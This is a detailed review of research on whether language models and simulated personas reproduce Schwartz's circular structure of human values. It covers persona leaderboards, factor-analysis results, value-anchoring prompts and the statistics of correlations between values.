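Ye and colleagues applied the same method to 791 blogs, and the results suggest that the scoring model does not impose the whole circle. Values from the same higher-order group mostly clustered together on the map, but conservation lay well away from the other three groups instead of directly opposite openness to change. If the scoring model's knowledge of the theory determined the results, the blogs should have produced a map closer to the full circle. However, it is unclear how well the free-text method measures people's values either, because its scores for the four higher-order values had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an established method that counts value-related words.

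### A five-factor circle and its relation to Schwartz's

Schwartz developed his theory for people, and models might have a circle of different values. To look for one, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected values from text that models had written, instead of starting with an existing theory (*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*). Removing near-duplicates left 123 values, such as equity, adventure and punctuality. They then scored free-text answers on all 123 and used principal component analysis to find groups of values that varied together.

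The analysis gave five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality correlated positively with each other and negatively with risk-taking. Ye and colleagues fitted a statistical model that places variables around a circle, and concluded that the five factors have a circular structure. This is a much weaker result than finding Schwartz's circle, because his theory predicts the order of the values. The order of these five factors came from the data, so there was no predicted order for the results to contradict.

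The factors' correlations with Schwartz's ten values are a better test. If the ten values form a circle, their correlations with any outside variable should rise and fall once going around it, as they do for religiosity in people. The table lists the published correlations in circular order. The last row, calculated for this report, gives the share of the variation in each column that a single smooth wave can explain. For random numbers, this share would average 0.22.

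| Schwartz value | Social responsibility | Risk-taking | Rule-following | Self-competence | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | 0.58 | −0.20 | 0.31 | −0.10 |
| Hedonism | −0.30 | 0.49 | −0.32 | 0.05 | −0.27 |
| Achievement | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Power | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Security | 0.32 | −0.78 | 0.62 | −0.06 | 0.21 |
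| Conformity | −0.12 | −0.72 | 0.42 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| Tradition | 0.19 | −0.57 | 0.36 | −0.06 | −0.11 |
| Benevolence | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Universalism | 0.41 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| Share explained by one wave | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

Risk-taking follows the circle closely. Its correlations are highest with self-direction and stimulation, decline through achievement and power, become strongly negative for the three conservation values and then rise again. Rule-following shows roughly the reverse pattern, so both factors support the opposition between openness to change and conservation. Social responsibility fits less well, although its correlation is highest with benevolence and lowest with power, as the opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement requires. Self-competence correlates mainly with achievement, and rationality fits the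 circle no better than random numbers do.

Ye and colleagues also used confirmatory factor analysis to compare their factors with Schwartz's values. CFI was 0.68 for their five factors, 0.56 for the four higher-order values and 0.23 for the ten values, all far below the usual standard of 0.90. RMSEA, where lower is better, slightly favoured Schwartz's values, at 0.10 and 0.11 compared with 0.12 for the five factors. The comparison puts Schwartz's theory at a disadvantage, because software assigned the 123 values to his categories by similarity of wording, while the five factors came from half of the same data. The method also does not suit values that shade into one another around a circle.

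The main difficulty is the choice of respondents. The 693 rows in the data set come from 33 models, each answering under 21 prompts. One prompt simply called the model a helpful assistant. The other 20 told it to answer as an assistant that desires a particular thing; 19 of them named Schwartz's 19 values, and the last named animal welfare. About 95% of the rows therefore come from models with an assigned value, and the correlations largely reflect how models respond to those assignments. If a prompt about excitement raises both stimulation and risk-taking, the two will correlate even if all 33 models are otherwise identical. Analysing only the 33 rows with the helpful-assistant prompt would show whether the wave in the risk-taking column also appears in differences between the models.

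## Simulated populations tested item by item

Each value score averages the answers to several questionnaire items, so a map of the values can look orderly even if those answers are inconsistent. The Flowers Team, a research group at the French institute Inria, tests the individual items on its *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard*, where 31 language models each play the same 50 people. None of the models reaches the usual standards for confirmatory factor analysis (CFA). However, the published scores are hard to interpret because they probably include many analyses that the software could not complete.

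### Fifty personas in conversation

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, developed the method on 21 models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mixtral. They instructed a model to play a particular person, such as Gandalf. A second copy of the model played a human user, opened with a set message such as "Tell me a joke", and chatted with the persona for a few turns. The researchers then inserted one PVQ-40 item as the user's next message and recorded the reply. They returned to the same point in the conversation for each of the 40 items, so no answer could influence another.

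The main measure is rank-order stability, which shows whether the personas keep their order on a value from one conversation to the next. If the order is stable and the simulated Joan of Arc scores higher on tradition than the simulated Elvis after a chat about grammar, she will also score higher after a chat about chess. For each value, Kovač and colleagues correlate the personas' order after one topic with their order after another, then average over all values and pairs of topics. A result of 1 means the order never changes, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

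Tests of the circle rely on correlations across personas, which describe the personas only if the differences between them are stable. When the ranking of personas on a value changes with every topic, the correlations mostly reflect chance or the preceding conversation.

The stability of personas' values was low in 2024. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, reached 0.50 with 50 real people as personas and 0.43 with 60 Tolkien characters. Kovač and colleagues compare this with 0.57 for children between ages 10 and 12, and 0.66 for adults between 20 and 28. The comparison favours the models, because the people had years to change and the personas only had a different chat. In longer conversations, Mixtral's stability with the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43. Each character's own ranking of the ten values stayed fairly stable over the same messages, which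 implies that the characters were drifting towards one shared profile and losing the variation that correlations between values depend on.

The leaderboard is a harder version of the test, with 50 new personas, balanced by gender, and nine conditions. In five conditions, conversations start from Reddit posts of different lengths, with a different post for each persona. In two, all personas share the same topic, chess or grammar. The last two have no conversation, and one of them uses the older Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) instead of the PVQ-40. Mixtral scores only 0.28 for stability on this version, while the best models score 0.81, so models have improved by more than the rise from 0.50 to 0.81 suggests.

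### The scores beside random answers

The leaderboard adds two tests of structure to those in the 2024 study. One maps the answers, starting from the theoretical circle, and reports Stress-1. The other is the magnifying-glass form of CFA, which fits a separate factor model for each higher-order value. The leaderboard also runs the same analysis on a dummy model that picks answers at random. The table gives scores for the dummy model and seven language models, as the Flowers Team listed them in August 2026.

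| Model | Rank-order stability | Stress-1 | CFI | SRMR | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | −0.01 | 0.293 | 0.376 | 0.622 | 0.592 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.81 | 0.159 | 0.845 | 0.100 | 0.148 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.151 | 0.707 | 0.248 | 0.287 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.159 | 0.741 | 0.207 | 0.252 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.68 | 0.181 | 0.719 | 0.246 | 0.262 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.178 | 0.620 | 0.347 | 0.353 |
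| Llama 4 Scout | 0.50 | 0.195 | 0.698 | 0.272 | 0.274 |
| phi-4 | 0.10 | 0.251 | 0.427 | 0.527 | 0.515 |
| Usual standard | none | none for 40 items | above 0.90 | below 0.08 | below 0.08 |

Llama 3.3 70B has the best Stress-1 of the 31 models, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B has the best result on all three CFA measures, but none of the models meets any of the CFA standards.

All 31 models have openly available weights, and the newest, such as Qwen3 and Llama 4 Scout, date from spring 2025. The leaderboard includes no GPT, Claude or Gemini models and none from 2026, so it has no results for the systems most people now use. Newer models do not always score higher, as Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Scout both score below the older Llama 3.3 70B on stability and Stress-1.

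The Stress-1 values can only be interpreted relative to the random baseline. The Flowers Team describe the map in two ways. In their account of the method, multidimensional scaling places all 40 items, but on their pages about individual models, a form of factor analysis reduces correlations between values to two dimensions. The baseline of 0.293 is also well below the 0.41 expected for 40 unrelated items under ordinary assumptions. The best model's 0.151 therefore can't be treated as nearly equal to the 0.13 from the item map of 10,439 Poles. The column does show that most models are much further from random answers than phi-4 is.

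Stress-1 and rank-order stability carry almost the same information, correlating at −0.96 across the 31 models. This is likely because both depend on how strongly the persona determines the answers. When the persona hardly affects the answers, the order of the personas is random, the correlations between items are close to zero, and the map looks like the baseline's.

### How many of the analyses failed

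Some scores on the pages for individual models are suspicious. For random answers to the SVS, CFI is exactly 0, and SRMR and RMSEA are exactly 1. A completed factor analysis would rarely produce that combination. A programmer may well have set these values as the worst possible result for cases where the software finds no solution.

The other rows fit this explanation. Each row averages four factor models, so each failure would add 0.25 to the row's SRMR and RMSEA. The table shows four of the nine conditions for random answers and the number of failures their averages imply.

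| Condition | CFI | SRMR | RMSEA | Implied failures out of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest Reddit posts | 0.715 | 0.324 | 0.258 | 1 |
| PVQ-40, no conversation | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 2 |
| Reddit posts of middling length | 0.250 | 0.766 | 0.750 | 3 |
| SVS, no conversation | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 4 |

In the second row, for instance, two failed analyses and two completed ones with a CFI of 1, an SRMR of 0.09 and an RMSEA of 0 would give exactly the published figures. This is an inference from the numbers, which match it closely, because the Flowers Team do not mention failed analyses when describing their method.

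If this is right, 21 of the 36 analyses of random answers failed, and the other 15 have an average CFI of 0.90, an SRMR of 0.09 and an RMSEA of 0.02. So whenever the software found a solution, random answers met the usual standards or came close, as unrelated items tend to do. The baseline's poor averages would come almost entirely from the failed analyses, and the gap between its RMSEA of 0.592 and the best model's 0.148 would mostly reflect how often the analysis ran.

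Even after this correction, the best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, would narrowly miss the standards for both CFI and RMSEA. Its SRMR of 0.100 is compatible with at most two failures, because with three the remaining analyses would need an average SRMR of 0.02, which is not credible with 50 respondents. Removing two failures would raise its CFI to 0.895 and lower its RMSEA to 0.098.

The ranking of the models is less certain. If Llama 3.3 70B's completed analyses had an SRMR of around 0.08, then six or seven of its 36 analyses must have failed, and the rest would have a CFI of about 0.86, similar to Qwen2.5-VL-72B's. Llama may rank lower on the CFA measures only because some of its analyses failed.

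Failures would also explain the odd results for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. On the PVQ-40 without a conversation, the Flowers Team report a CFI of 0.828, an SRMR of 0.108 and an RMSEA of 0.123 for it, which are close to the best averages on the leaderboard. After one set of Reddit posts, the values are 0, 1 and 1. Phi-4 seems able to simulate a population but to lose the personas once a conversation starts, which its overall CFI of 0.427 doesn't show.

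Fifty personas are too few for factor analysis. The model for conservation covers 13 items and three values, so the software must estimate 29 quantities from 50 rows. Estimation can also fail if every persona gives the same answer to an item. Doubling the sample may not be enough. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tried three-factor models on samples of 100 simulated employees but left the results out of their scores because the models did not converge reliably for the shorter scales.

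The leaderboard also has no human results for comparison. Human data often fall short of the standards too, even in Schwartz and Cieciuch's cultural groups, which were far larger than 50. Running the same code on random sets of 50 people who had answered the PVQ-40 would show how much of the shortfall comes from the models and how much from the sample size.

### Why the maps look better than the items

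Rozen and colleagues found reasonably good maps for several models that played simulated people. Comparing the two tests in detail resolves much of the apparent conflict between this result and the leaderboard.

Averaging the items for each value reduces noise. The PVQ-40 has an average of four items per value and a typical human reliability of 0.64, which implies that two items for the same value correlate at only about 0.31. If the true correlation between two opposing values is −0.6, their averages will correlate at about −0.6 × 0.64, or −0.38, but a single item from each will correlate at only about −0.6 × 0.31, or −0.19. With 50 respondents, sampling error typically shifts a correlation by 0.14, so even in human data the opposition is clear between the averages but barely visible between individual items.

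The models in Rozen and colleagues' study also had an easier task, because they gave all their answers in one reply. The leaderboard asks each item separately, so only the persona and the conversation can make the 40 answers consistent. But the conversation could also create correlations that have nothing to do with the persona. Most conditions give each persona a different Reddit post, and a post about religion could raise one persona's scores on every tradition and conformity item, making these two neighbouring values correlate.

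The indices also differ. Even a weak circular pattern can have a low Procrustes disparity, while confirmatory factor analysis (CFA) additionally requires the items for neighbouring values to separate.

The two studies agree where they overlap. Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8B version both in Rozen and colleagues' experiment and on every column of the leaderboard. Together, the results suggest that models have learned roughly which values go together in people but don't apply this knowledge consistently to every item. A simulated population can thus have benevolence opposite power on its map even when different benevolence items give high scores to different personas.

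### GPT-4o and 7,290 personas

A much larger simulated population gave cleaner results, though mainly for a different questionnaire. In *Beyond words*, Chulvi, Ángel Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o simulate a wide range of people answering scales of psychological needs and human values. They included a newly developed scale, which could not have been in the model's training data, to check that it was not just repeating published findings. They conclude that GPT-4o has implicit theories of how a person with given characteristics would answer, and that it applies them consistently enough to both the established scale and the new one.

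The detailed figures come from *Beyond Words*, a summary by Symanto, a company that sells psychological text analysis and elsewhere calls the study its own research. The study used 7,290 personas that combined gender, seven life stages, education, income, cultural background and a profile of the Big Five personality traits. GPT-4o's answers to an established scale of needs such as autonomy and competence reproduced the six factors found among people in four countries. An extended 40-item version, which added excitement and transcendence, gave ten clean factors (CFI = 0.998, RMSEA = 0.041).

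Those two figures are far better than anything on the leaderboard, but they are about needs. For Schwartz's values, Symanto reports only that GPT-4o reproduced seven of nine compatibilities and seven of 12 conflicts. The second count is unimpressive because, if each of the 12 pairs had an even chance of coming out as a conflict, seven or more would do so 39% of the time. The same calculation gives 9% for seven or more of the nine compatibilities.

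Uncentred scores would also tend to produce more compatibilities than conflicts, because raters who score everything highly hide the oppositions. Symanto doesn't say whether the scores were centred, or how strong a correlation had to be to count. Its own explanation is that GPT-4o missed conflicts about social change and minority worldviews because its training favours mainstream views. The data may support that, but the count alone doesn't show whether GPT-4o represents society incompletely or just tends to agree.

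The design of the personas also matters. They had explicit trait scores, and a trait such as agreeableness overlaps with benevolence. These scores supply part of the variation needed to produce the circle, whereas cultural background, according to Symanto, made almost no difference to the answers. Trait scores can have a strong effect. In an older study, *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality* gave GPT-4 the Big Five profiles of real people, and the model's answers were more consistent and fell into more distinct factors than those people's own answers. A very good item-level fit can therefore be a sign that the simulated answers are more orderly than real ones.

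### What reduced variation does to correlations

Even with the models of 2026, simulated respondents' answers still vary less than real people's. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them answer 68 items about work. A simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 across items, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, found that simulated answers to the World Values Survey for ten countries also varied less than real ones. The answers varied more when prompts used personas based on real respondents' values than when they only named a country, but still much less than real answers.

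Less variation can push correlations in either direction, depending on which part of the variation is missing. Part of the variance in an item is shared with related items, and the rest is specific to that item. Suppose each part is 0.5 in people, so that two related items correlate at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 0.5. Now let the total variance fall from 1 to 0.6:

| Respondents | Shared variance | Specific variance | Correlation |
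|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Simulated, with less specific variance | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 |
| Simulated, with less shared variance | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The last row describes personas that hardly differ, which is the likely problem with the weaker models on the leaderboard. The middle row describes personas that differ, but only in predictable ways. Most of the evidence from 2026 points to this problem.

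The clearest measurements come from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), which simulated respondents to three American opinion surveys using personas that listed age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Answers to unrelated questions, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, correlated between 1.6 and 4.6 times as strongly as they do in people. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variance as it does in people, and answers varied too little among supporters of the same party. The newest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was the most extreme on all these measures. But it answered all the questions in one request, while the two open models answered them separately, so the format may partly explain its greater consistency.

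Although opinions differ from values, the same distortion would affect Schwartz's circle. If a persona's party determines most of its answers, the population varies mainly along one axis and the circle flattens towards a line, as seems to have happened with the four chatbots. The personas in Rozen and colleagues' study had no party, which may have limited the distortion.

Excessive coherence also makes factor analysis and maps look better than they should. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave recent models detailed information about real people, including earlier survey answers, and asked them to complete personality questionnaires as those people. The items often grouped into roughly the right traits. But for more than half of the items, the link to the trait differed in strength from the link in the human data, and it was often stronger.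 In Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's study, simulated employees produced significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where real employees showed none. Their factors also did not reliably match the human ones. On a work engagement scale, ten of the 37 models matched the human factors no better than randomly shuffled items would.

Adding randomness restores the spread of the answers and weakens the correlations between them. Abels and colleagues widen each persona's range of likely answers without changing its average, and the resulting distributions look much more human. But if the answers to different questions are drawn separately, the added variation is just noise, which can lower an inflated correlation to the human level without making the personas any more like people.

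Bang and colleagues compared simulated answers with those of people who took the same survey twice, ten days apart. Raising the temperature, adding invented life stories or instructing the personas to hold mixed views brought the Qwen model's correlations closer to the human ones, but the personas' answers were only 33% to 59% as reliable as people's. When the researchers made the same personas answer consistently, the correlations moved away from the human ones again. In a study of values, checking rank-order stability would reveal this kind of inconsistency, which can't be seen in a map or a correlation table from a single round of answers.

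Their own solution gives each persona stable traits: a level of interest in politics, a few departures from the party line, and a rating of "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important for each of six values based on Schwartz's. At equal reliability, these personas reproduced the correlations between opinions better than any of the six other kinds they tried, although the errors still exceeded the difference between two samples of people. However, they drew the six value ratings independently, so a persona that finds tradition very important is as likely as any other to find self-direction very important. If these personas filled in the PVQ-40 and followed their instructions, the conflicts between values would largely vanish, and the population would fail the test of the circle even though it simulates public opinion well.

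## Value anchoring: how naming one value produces the circle

Personas with six independently drawn value ratings would fail the test of the circle because their instructions fix too much. Value anchoring gives each simulated person only one value and leaves the rest to the model. In Rozen and colleagues' experiment, this prompt had by far the lowest average disparity from the human map, at 0.15. Both the models and the way the researchers chose the anchors contributed to that result.

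### The anchor phrases

Rozen and colleagues added one sentence to the basic prompt, instructing the model to answer "as a person that is" followed by a phrase such as "developing your own original ideas and opinions". They took the phrases from the Best-Worst Refined Values scale, a different questionnaire for the same 19 values, so that no prompt would repeat an item from the PVQ-RR. The list has 20 phrases, one for each value and one for animal welfare.

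The anchor phrases don't repeat the items, but some come close. The anchor for interpersonal conformity is "making sure you never upset or annoy others", and a PVQ-RR item that Rozen and colleagues print for the same value is about never annoying anyone. The anchor for benevolence-caring and one of its items are both about looking after people one is close to. A model could therefore give the named value a high score just by matching words, so its scores for the other 18 values are more informative.

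An anchor's wording can also fail to express the intended value. For societal security, the model has to answer as a person who is "living in a safe and stable society". This describes a person's circumstances rather than what they value, and someone who has always been safe might take safety for granted. Rozen and colleagues do not report results for individual anchors, so it is unclear how the models interpreted this one.

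If all 20 phrases were used equally often, each accounts for 15 of the 300 runs. At temperature 0, those 15 runs mostly repeat one male and one female answer sheet, so the sample has about 40 different sheets rather than 300.

Differences between anchors probably also explain why temperature had so little effect with value anchoring. When the temperature rose from 0 to 0.7, Gemma 2 9B's disparity nearly doubled with the basic prompt but hardly changed with value anchoring. Chance has little influence on the correlations if the anchors change the scores much more than chance does.

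### The anchored-score curve

To find out why anchoring works, Rozen and colleagues plotted how a value's score depends on its distance from the anchor. For each anchor, they arranged the 19 values' scores in circular order and shifted them around the circle so that the anchor was at position zero. They then averaged the shifted sets of scores.

This procedure removes differences in the general popularity of values, leaving only the effect of distance from the anchor. A model may rate benevolence high and power low whatever the anchor, but each position on the curve averages over all 19 values, so their popularity affects every position equally.

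The curve peaks at the named value, stays high for its neighbours and is lowest for values on the opposite side of the circle. It is close to a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B. Yet Gemma had one of the lowest disparities with value anchoring, while GPT-4, whose curve followed the wave, had the highest, at 0.23. The average curve is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model's map will match the human one. Averaging over 19 anchors can produce a smooth curve even if several anchors have irregular effects.

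### From the curve to the correlations

A sine-shaped curve leads directly to Schwartz's circle. Suppose the ten values lie 36 degrees apart, and a respondent anchored at angle α scores the value at angle θ as

score = a + b·cos(θ − α).

Here a is the respondent's average score and b is the strength of the anchor's effect. If the anchors are evenly spaced around the circle, every value's scores have mean a and variance b²/2 across respondents, because the square of a cosine averages one half over a full circle.

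The covariance of two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is the average of b²·cos(θ₁ − α)·cos(θ₂ − α) over all the anchors. A standard identity turns the product of the cosines into half the sum of cos(θ₁ − θ₂) and cos(θ₁ + θ₂ − 2α). The second of these averages zero when the anchors are evenly spaced, so the covariance is (b²/2)·cos(θ₁ − θ₂). Dividing by the variance gives

correlation = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

This is exactly the ideal circle.

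The strength of the effect, b, no longer appears in the result, so without noise, a model whose scores move by a tenth of a point produces the same correlations as one whose scores move by two points. A model that always gave the named value its lowest score and the opposite value its highest would also produce the same perfect circle, so the map alone cannot show that a model followed its instructions.

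Noise makes the strength matter again. If each score also contains independent noise with variance n², every correlation shrinks by the factor

(b²/2) / (b²/2 + n²).

With b = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is two thirds. With a standard deviation of 1, the factor is one third, and neighbouring values correlate at only 0.27. All the correlations shrink by the same factor, so with enough respondents the map keeps its shape and the Procrustes disparity stays at 0.

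The next table compares the sine-shaped curve with two simpler responses to the anchor. In the first, the model raises the named value by a full point and its two neighbours by half a point, and leaves the other seven unchanged. In the second, it raises only the named value.

| Circular distance | Sine-shaped curve | With noise (b = 1, SD 0.5) | Named value and neighbours raised | Only named value raised |
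|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.81 | +0.54 | +0.55 | −0.11 |
| 2 | +0.31 | +0.21 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| 3 | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.54 | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| 5 | −1.00 | −0.67 | −0.36 | −0.11 |

If a model raises only its score for the value named in the prompt, every pair of values has the same correlation, −0.11, so no circle appears. Centred random answers give the same correlation.

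Raising the ratings of the named value's neighbours as well is enough to put the values in the right order. Multidimensional scaling would place them in an even ring with a disparity of 0 from the ideal circle. But values three, four and five steps apart all have the same correlation, so the answers show no special conflict between opposites. A low disparity therefore can't show whether a model represents the whole circle or only which values are neighbours.

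The spacing of the anchors matters as much as the curve. If a researcher used only two anchors, self-direction and security, with a model that follows the sine-shaped curve perfectly, every correlation would be +1 or −1. The map would show two clumps instead of a circle, even though the model responded to each anchor exactly as before. Hedonism and achievement, which are neighbours, would correlate at −1, while hedonism and benevolence, which are four steps apart, would correlate at +1.

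In an anchored study, the researcher sets the population's positions on the circle by choosing which values to name, and the model produces the curve of ratings around each named value. Nobody assigns positions to the people in a human survey, so a circle in their answers shows both that people differ along its two axes and that each person's priorities fit together.

### Ten value prompts and five simulated populations

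To test the effect of the population directly, Yehudai and colleagues gave the PVQ-40 to seven open models with ten prompts, one for each value, and ran each prompt 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. Each prompt told the model to imagine being a person who greatly values, for example, power, and added a definition based on Schwartz's work. This avoids the ambiguity of "a person that is".

They then mixed the answers into five populations. Three of these use proportions from an earlier study of people, in which up to 53% had no single dominant value. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models.

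| Population | Composition | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% for each value prompt | 79.4 | 73.6–84.4 |
| Normalised | human proportions, without people who have no dominant value | 80.9 | 75.2–88.4 |
| Even | human proportions, with the 53% divided equally among the ten prompts | 81.8 | 75.7–87.3 |
| No priming | human proportions, with unprompted runs as the 53% | 82.8 | 76.8–88.4 |
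| Model-specific | more weight for prompts that gave more human-like correlations | 78.8 | 71.1–86.6 |

Each figure is one minus the Procrustes disparity, multiplied by 100, although Yehudai and colleagues label it a correlation in their results table. Rozen and colleagues report correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 between the anchored and human structures, and these correlations match the square root of one minus the disparity. The same disparity of 0.10 can therefore be reported as a similarity of 90 or a correlation of 0.95.

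On the 100-point scale, a map of ten randomly placed values would score about 17 against an evenly spaced ring, and a map with four clumps, one for each higher-order value, would score about 82. The simulated populations do far better than chance, but on average they match the human map only about as well as four clumps match an even ring. This comparison is approximate because the human map is not evenly spaced. Yehudai and colleagues name the sources of their human data on behaviour but not the source of the human map.

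They conclude that the population mix matters more than model size, but the choice of model mattered more than the mix. The averages for the five populations differ by only four points, while those for the seven models differ by 12, from 74.5 for GPT-OSS-20B to 86.7 for Mixtral 8x7B. GPT-OSS-120B, also among the newest models, averaged just 77.2.

The normalised and no-priming populations contain the ten value prompts in the same proportions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the unprompted runs. Adding these runs raised similarity for six of the seven models, and the average change across all seven was an increase of 1.9 points. Yehudai and colleagues infer that a model without a value prompt is the best stand-in for a person with no dominant value.

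That may be right, but the improvement could have another cause. If the unprompted runs barely varied and had the same average profile as the value-prompted ones, adding them would reduce every variance and covariance by the same factor and leave the correlations unchanged. For the map to improve, the unprompted runs must either vary in a structured way or have a different average profile.

A different profile is plausible, since chatbots tend to rate benevolence and universalism high and power low. If the unprompted runs do this more than the value-prompted average, pooling the two groups strengthens the positive correlation between benevolence and universalism and the negative correlation of both with power. The map would then look more human because of the model's usual value ranking, even if its unprompted answers did not resemble those of people without a dominant value. Publishing the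 average profile of the unprompted runs would help show whether this happened.

### Steering GPT-4o with items that do not describe values

*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) shows how an anchor affects GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions. It contains 520 pairs, each made up of a realistic question and a possible response. The questions draw on ones that people had put to chatbots, an internet forum and an advice column. An average of 46 people rated each response for how similar it was to their own thoughts, and they also filled in the PVQ-21. A pair measures a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with people's scores for that value. Models rate the same responses.

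Han and colleagues gave GPT-4o a profile that named and defined one value, then measured how much each value score changed compared with using no profile. The power profile changed the scores almost exactly as Schwartz's theory predicts. It raised power by 0.55 and its neighbour achievement by 0.49, and lowered universalism, its opposite, by 1.10 and benevolence by 0.86.

Some prompts raised another value more than the one they named. The security prompt raised security by 0.56 but self-direction, its opposite, by 0.84. The benevolence prompt raised benevolence by only 0.11 and security by 1.08, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. A simpler explanation is that benevolence had little room to rise. It was already among GPT-4o's highest values without a profile, and seven of the nine prompts for other values lowered it.

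Averaging the results by distance removes most of the irregularities. In the next table, the second column gives the average change in a value's score by its distance from the named value. The third gives the average correlation between value scores across the ten steered versions of GPT-4o, treated as ten respondents. Both columns are calculated from the changes Han and colleagues published.

| Circular distance | Average change in score | Average correlation | Ideal circle |
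|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (named value) | +0.47 | – | – |
| 1 | +0.22 | +0.38 | +0.81 |
| 2 | +0.07 | +0.12 | +0.31 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.23 | −0.43 | −0.81 |
| 5 | −0.18 | −0.49 | −1.00 |

The changes roughly follow the anchored-score curve, and the correlations are about half the size of those in the ideal circle. But with only ten respondents, the individual correlations are uncertain, and they vary widely around these averages. Among neighbours, achievement and power correlate at +0.90, but power and security at −0.27. Security correlates at +0.65 with universalism, which is four steps away, and at +0.19 with self-direction, its opposite.

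Part of the pattern may also come from how Han and colleagues score the answers. They found 549 sufficiently strong correlations between their 520 pairs and Schwartz's values, so some pairs relate to more than one value. If a response counts towards both achievement and power, agreeing with it raises both scores. The correlations also come from human ratings, which already reflect how values go together in people.

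### Whether anchored correlations are too strong

A simulated population could have the right map and still exaggerate the relationships between values, because Procrustes analysis rescales maps before comparing them. Checking for exaggeration requires the correlations between individual values. For the questionnaires, Rozen et al. and Yehudai et al. publish maps and similarity scores, but not these correlations.

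Exaggeration is likely for two reasons. Every anchored persona has one overriding priority, whereas about half of people have none. Human answers also contain more noise, from misread items, changing moods and experiences unrelated to the circle. In the formula for noise, anchored personas therefore have a larger b and a smaller n, and both differences bring the correlations closer to the ideal values.

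The reliability of human scores sets a rough upper limit on how strongly they can correlate. The ten PVQ-40 scores have an average reliability of 0.64, so even if people's true priorities formed an ideal circle, their scores would correlate at only about 0.52 (0.81 × 0.64) for neighbouring values and about −0.64 for opposite ones. If anchored answers to the PVQ-40 showed stronger correlations than these, they would be more orderly than human answers could be.

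The steered versions of GPT-4o stay within this limit on average, but their correlations are stronger than those in the human chat logs at every circular distance. Both comparisons are rough because the chat-log scores came from single conversations, while the GPT-4o scores came from many question-and-response pairs, which averages out much of the noise.

If anchoring exaggerates the correlations, adding unprompted runs would not necessarily correct them. If the unprompted runs have the same average profile as the anchored runs and hardly vary, the correlations barely change, even when unprompted runs make up 53% of the population. Weaker anchors, such as a person who values power somewhat more than most people do, would address the exaggeration more directly.

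### The charge of circularity

A sceptic could say that the circle appears in the answers because value anchoring puts it in the prompts. The researchers take their anchors from Schwartz's list of values, which covers the whole circle, and then measure the same values with his questionnaire. Any model that follows the prompt will produce large differences between respondents in the values that the questionnaire measures.

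Rozen and colleagues reply that each prompt refers to only one value and gives no instructions about the others. They argue that the models use that value as context for all their answers, and that the circle shows an implicit understanding of how human values relate.

If a model only raised the value named in the anchor, every pair of values would have a correlation of −0.11. The order of the values on the map must therefore come from which other values the model raises and lowers. For example, an anchor about obeying rules contains no instruction to raise tradition or lower stimulation.

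The reply is less convincing for prompts that include a definition. Yehudai and colleagues' prompt for self-direction mentions exploring and curiosity, which are close to the novelty and varied experiences in their prompt for stimulation. Their prompts for security and conformity mention social order and obedience. A model could raise its scores for some neighbouring values because the definitions overlap. The definitions also overlap with the questionnaire. The prompt for tradition mentions being humble, and a tradition item in Carepatron's *Portrait Values Questionnaire (40-item ver)*, a copy of the PVQ-40, is about being humble and modest.

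The definitions seem to affect the result. In a separate test, Yehudai and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with statements about politics, ethics, personality and other topics, with 50 statements for each behaviour or view. They correlated the patterns of agreement produced by the four higher-order values. With the full prompts, openness to change correlated negatively with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence. These oppositions were less consistent when the prompts gave only the value's name.

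That test also supports anchoring, because most of its statements have little to do with Schwartz's questionnaires. If the prompts worked only by matching the wording of value items, agreement with political statements would not follow the same oppositions. It is a coarser test than one of the full circle, though, because four higher-order values can be arranged around a circle in only three ways.

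In one condition of another experiment, Yehudai and colleagues gave models a PVQ filled in by a value-prompted model, instead of a prompt that named a value. The models then answered questionnaires about behaviour, including donations, everyday habits and personality. The resulting links between values and behaviour had an average correlation of 0.42 with those found in people, compared with 0.59 when the prompt named and defined the value.

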